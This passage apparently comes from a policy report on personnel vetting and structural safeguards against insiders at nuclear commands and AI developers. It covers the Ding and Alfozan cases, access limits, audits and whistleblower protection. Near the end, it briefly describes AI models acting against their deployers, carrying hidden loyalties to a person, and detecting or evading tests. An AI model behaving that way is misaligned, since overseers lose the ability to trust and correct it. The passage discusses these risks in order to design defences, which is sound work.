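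No vetting body fits easily with an elected presidency, so it makes more sense to limit what a president can do alone. A bill by Congressman Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey would require a declaration of war from Congress before a nuclear first strike. It would apply to every president, so nobody would have to judge whether a particular one was sane. McMullen told Radiolab that she liked checks and balances but feared the bill would create doubt in an adversary's mind. Her worry is fair, but the bill would still let the president retaliate against a nuclear attack, and deterrence depends mostly on that threat.

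Fixed criteria would make it harder to turn a security check into a test of personal loyalty. The Department of Defense manual already bars subordinate organisations from adding requirements to the reliability programme, so a commander can't add a question about the president's policies. But the existing criteria are broad enough for a determined official to use against a critic. To better protect people like Hering, a rule could state that lawful dissent and questions about the legality of orders never count against someone.

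An appeal offers little protection if nobody outside the agency can hear it. VanderMolen won because the Air Force had ignored its own procedures. But in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not review a decision to deny a security clearance unless Congress had specifically allowed it. In *Foote v. Moniz*, Kavanaugh (2014) applied the same principle to the Energy Department's reliability programme. Ronnie Foote alleged that a psychologist had recommended against certifying him because of his race. The appeals court dismissed his case without deciding whether that was true. It regarded certification as a prediction about national security that judges should leave to the agency.

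Judges are probably no better than psychologists at predicting who will betray a secret, but they are better placed to decide whether an official discriminated, used a forbidden criterion or punished someone for asking a legal question. Congress could let courts examine those matters and leave the prediction to the agency. Even then, an appeal could come too late to stop an abuse of power; VanderMolen won about six years after his discharge.

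People who refuse or report also need protection during the dispute. The Air Force could have moved Hering to another post at the same rank, as he asked, which would have dealt with its worry about launch crews without teaching other officers to stay silent. The Air Force's manual already contained the right principle in VanderMolen's case, but his superiors broke it, so somebody outside the chain of command would have to enforce such a rule. Some people would abuse the protection to obstruct decisions they merely disliked, so it should cover refusing to take part and reporting to an authorised body, but not sabotage.

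A leader with enough support can still dismantle all these protections. Forethought concedes this about its proposals for AI, but argues that no single leader could remove some safeguards, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. It also argues that powerful people have good reason to accept such limits while none of them knows who would end up in control. That argument is much weaker once one of them expects to win.

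## What do AI developers check, and what would protect them better?

The leading AI developers publish a fair amount about how they control access to their models, but very little about how they vet the people who have that access. Limiting what any one person can do would probably protect developers more than judging character better. But security specialists designed most of these limits with engineers in mind, and few of the limits would restrain a chief executive.

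### Published commitments and press reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its security standard and wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company.

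Both companies have also described limits on access. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that staff need approval from more than one person to access sensitive resources such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. In 2025, Anthropic announced a similar two-person rule for its weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security as models become more capable, and describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

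These commitments concern systems and models. An outsider can't learn from them what a background check covers, how often the company repeats it, or how many candidates fail. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of vetting would help a malicious applicant prepare. The lack of published detail therefore doesn't show that the companies do little vetting.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI, among others, had tightened screening of staff and recruits because of fears about Chinese espionage. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could know about certain projects and had added fingerprint checks to some rooms. These reports suggest that concern about foreign spies has driven most of the change.

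The law requires little more. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain their plans for managing risks from using their own models internally, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require protection against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models. It binds only its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

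### Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the computing systems that train large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company.

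Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding visited the company, Rongshu, in late 2022 and began attending investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

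In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The ruling concerned the period from May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was copying the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

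On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The judge considered the usual range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him.

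The evidence applies best to commercial ambition. Ding wanted to run a technology company and took designs that would help him do so, so his case is weak evidence about people who act for a cause or want political power. It also shows the problem of timing, because a background check in 2019 could not have found a business plan from 2022. Google had a better chance of catching him by noticing the uploads or his undeclared outside job, or by comparing his badge records with his travel.

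### Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

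According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint alleges that Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up executives' locations and meetings. Investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building and hiding recorders. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him checking behind the television on 5 October, and staff found a second device in his bag that day. He had no permission to enter the room, which suggests that only a rule restricted access, or that the lock was poor.

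Prosecutors later made broader allegations. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI in September. They say he was often in touch with people linked to the Saudi government. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports their claim that a member of the Saudi military paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the recording.

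Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a judge first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk. The court released him in November on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked a judge in December to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. His trial should begin in January 2027.

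Nobody has established a motive, and a jury could convict him of the recording without deciding whether he acted for a government, for his own career or for some other reason. His history would have reassured most employers, since he had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had lived in California for about a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that he had spoken of eventually returning to work in Saudi Arabia's technology industry, an ordinary hope for someone working abroad.

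OpenAI says its security team used AI to identify him, and that it has no indication he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the company caught him through a physical object and records of what he did. He had worked there for about 14 months by then.

### Does nationality stand in for intention?

Both men are foreign nationals, and their cases have strengthened calls to restrict foreign staff at American AI companies. There is a serious argument for extra care, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives or offer him a career at home, and an American employer may have no way to check his past in his home country. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also describes North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs with stolen identities. A thorough identity check could stop such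 people whatever they believe.

But nationality is a crude guide to intent. Suppose a developer employs 4,000 people, 1,600 of them foreign nationals, and four employees mean to pass secrets abroad, three of them foreign. Barring foreign nationals would remove three of the four, along with 1,597 innocent people. Only 0.19% of the people excluded would be spies, compared with 0.1% of the whole staff. The company would also lose much of its talent. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI researchers, found that in 2022 about as many leading researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China as in the United States.

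A nationality rule can miss citizens who act for a foreign government. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also charged a Saudi colleague. A rule against foreign staff would have kept out the colleague but not Abouammo.

Nationality is at best a rough sign that a foreign government could pressure someone. It is almost no help in identifying who might want power at home, since most senior American executives and officials are citizens.

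Suspicion can also do harm. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics failed and critics accused it of casting suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. If foreign engineers expect to be suspected whatever they do, they may be less willing to report an approach from their own government.

Rules about conduct would be more precise. A company could require everyone in a sensitive post to declare outside jobs and foreign contacts. Ding would have had to disclose his talks with Rongshu or break the rule, and an American with a secret foreign employer would face the same choice.

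### What government vetting would add

The US government has begun to offer AI developers help, and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists personnel vetting as one form of it. Government vetting could add protection because private companies can't search intelligence files, and because lying to a federal investigator can be a crime.

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting government clearances for AI staff who handle model weights or sensitive research. Investigators would examine finances, foreign contacts, drug use, employment and social media, then repeat the checks periodically. The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with industry, government and civil society leaders, who ranked many possible projects. They ranked these background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Auditing protocols and tamper-resistant hardware for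 model weights were both in the top ten for importance. The rankings reflect expert opinion, and some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, although RAND had outsiders review the paper.

The fullest design for private vetting is in Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft aims to protect AI developers against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It sorts posts into five levels:

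- Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company rescreens people every 13 to 18 months, most often at the top level.
- From the third level, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work.
- From the fourth, they give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references.
- At the fifth, which covers people with custody of model weights, restrictions continue after they leave the company.

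Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private imitation of a government clearance, but describe private vetting as "inherently limited". They leave open whether it could be enough without government involvement.

Government involvement would help most against foreign agents, because intelligence agencies may already know something about them. It would do little to find an engineer who privately decides that only she can be trusted with the company's AI. Ana Montes held a full government clearance for 16 years, even though her opinions about US policy were on file.

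Unlike private vetting, government vetting could also let an administration exclude engineers from advanced AI work because they are likely to refuse its orders, much as the Air Force removed missile officers who asked awkward questions. If the plotter were the head of state, he would himself influence the vetting. Fixed criteria and court review would reduce this danger, as they would for existing clearances.

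President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Press accounts mention no specific commitment on staff vetting, though a company could count vetting as an internal control. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

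### Reports to regulators and outside audits

Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report regularly on whether an insider would have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Under motive, a company would describe its background checks and say how many people it had flagged. Under opportunity, it would say how many employees had each kind of access, including access to models without the usual safety filters. The company would send these details to regulators in a confidential annex.

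Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged people, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence of safety. This is doubtful because a low number could equally mean that the screen is too lax, as with the federal checks on pathogen researchers. Access counts are more useful because a regulator can interpret them without knowing the base rate. If 400 people can copy a model and only 30 need to, the company has an obvious problem to fix. Delaney and colleagues also concede that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk.

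Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine AI companies as well as their models. Auditors would interview staff and review governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the fourth they could rule out significant deception by the company itself.

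An executive who secretly diverts computing power, or orders a change to a model's training, is deceiving the company's auditors. But Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two audit levels are not yet feasible, and recommend level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at that level would make such a plan harder to hide, but would not reliably expose it.

### Safeguards that don't depend on character

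The measures differ most in whether they still work when the person giving the orders is the threat:

| Measure | Insider it can stop | Does it bind executives? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | People with false identities, known foreign ties or bad records | Rarely, since they usually control it |
| Approval by two or more people | Anyone acting alone | Only if they can't choose, pressure or replace the approver |
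| Limits on access | People who don't need the system for their work | Only if the limits apply to them too |
| Tamper-resistant logs | People who fear exposure | If someone outside their control keeps and reads the logs |
| Outside auditors | People who must hide changes in records or systems | Yes, if they can't dismiss the auditors or restrict what they see |
| Checks of models for secret loyalties | Anyone who has altered a model's training | If outsiders test the version in actual use |
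| Protected reporting | Anyone who needs help or leaves witnesses | Yes, if reports can go outside the company |

Limiting access is the clearest example of how structural controls can do more than screening. Suppose 500 people can copy a model's weights, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. There is a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 is willing. Cutting the group to 50 reduces that chance to 5%. Keeping all 500 but using a screen that catches 80% of willing thieves reduces it only to about 10%. If the screen catches just 10% of them, as might happen with composed insiders, the chance is still 36%. Cutting access also doesn't require judging anyone's reliability, though the 50 who remain may be senior people with more opportunity to do harm.

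Hardware can limit even insiders who keep their access. Thiergart and colleagues propose storing model weights in isolated enclosures with a physical cap on how fast data can leave. If the cap were one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, whatever the thief's motive. The cap would not hinder an executive who wanted to use the model inside the company. Their draft is mainly meant to defend against foreign states, and it makes the company's own security chief or site security manager responsible for accrediting the buildings.

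### Who chooses the second person?

Requiring two people to approve a change works well when the second is independent of the first. Suppose 40 engineers can approve a change to a model's training, and each has a one-in-200 chance of agreeing to an improper one. If the system picks the approver at random, an insider acting alone has a one-in-200 chance of success. If he can choose the approver and knows his colleagues well enough to tell who would agree, his chance rises to 18%, because he needs only one of the 40 to be willing.

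An executive can also give orders. If one engineer in five would approve an improper change on the chief executive's instructions, he has an 89% chance of finding at least one willing approver among ten engineers. Each engineer who refused would be a witness, which might deter him, but only if witnesses could report him safely. A few grave decisions, such as removing a model's safeguards or giving one office sole use of it, could require a second approval from a board member or outside body. An AI system shouldn't be able to give the second approval if the person asking for it also controls the system.

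Logs have a similar weakness, because a tamper-resistant log prevents people from changing an entry later but doesn't guarantee that the entry was true. Google's badge system would have accurately recorded a scan of Ding's badge without showing who scanned it. The people who read the log also need the authority to question an executive's order. If an auditor held a copy, the executive at least couldn't delete the evidence.

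### Testing the AI instead of the person

If someone builds a secret loyalty into an AI system, others can test the system. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes treating AI models in sensitive government work as insiders and testing in realistic conditions whether they would abuse their access. It focuses on models that act against the wishes of the people who deploy them, but testers could use the same approach to look for loyalty to a particular person.

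Models are in some ways much easier to test than people. A tester can put thousands of copies of a model in the same tempting situation and examine its internal workings. Delaney and colleagues recommend training models to misbehave, then checking whether the company's monitoring catches them. This gives an estimate of the monitoring's sensitivity, which nobody has been able to measure for human insiders who act from conviction.

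The estimate may be too optimistic, because a loyalty that testers plant could be easier to find than one a skilled plotter has hidden. Models can sometimes detect tests, and a secret loyalty might affect behaviour only in a constitutional crisis that nobody thought to simulate. The plotter might also run the tests, or give the testers a clean version of the model. Outside testers would therefore need the model's training records and proof that the version they examined was the one in use.

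### Protecting people who report

Technical safeguards still depend on somebody reporting what they find. SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for disclosing catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports, excluding any director or officer accused in a report. That exclusion is one of the few existing rules designed to address wrongdoing by a company's leaders.

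The law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An infrastructure engineer who notices that the chief executive's office has taken over a large share of the computing power may not be covered. Extending protection to contractors and all technical staff would help, as would a regulator with enough expertise to judge a report quickly. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the regulator should check the facts before it restricts anyone. It could often do this using the company's records, without judging the accused executive's character.
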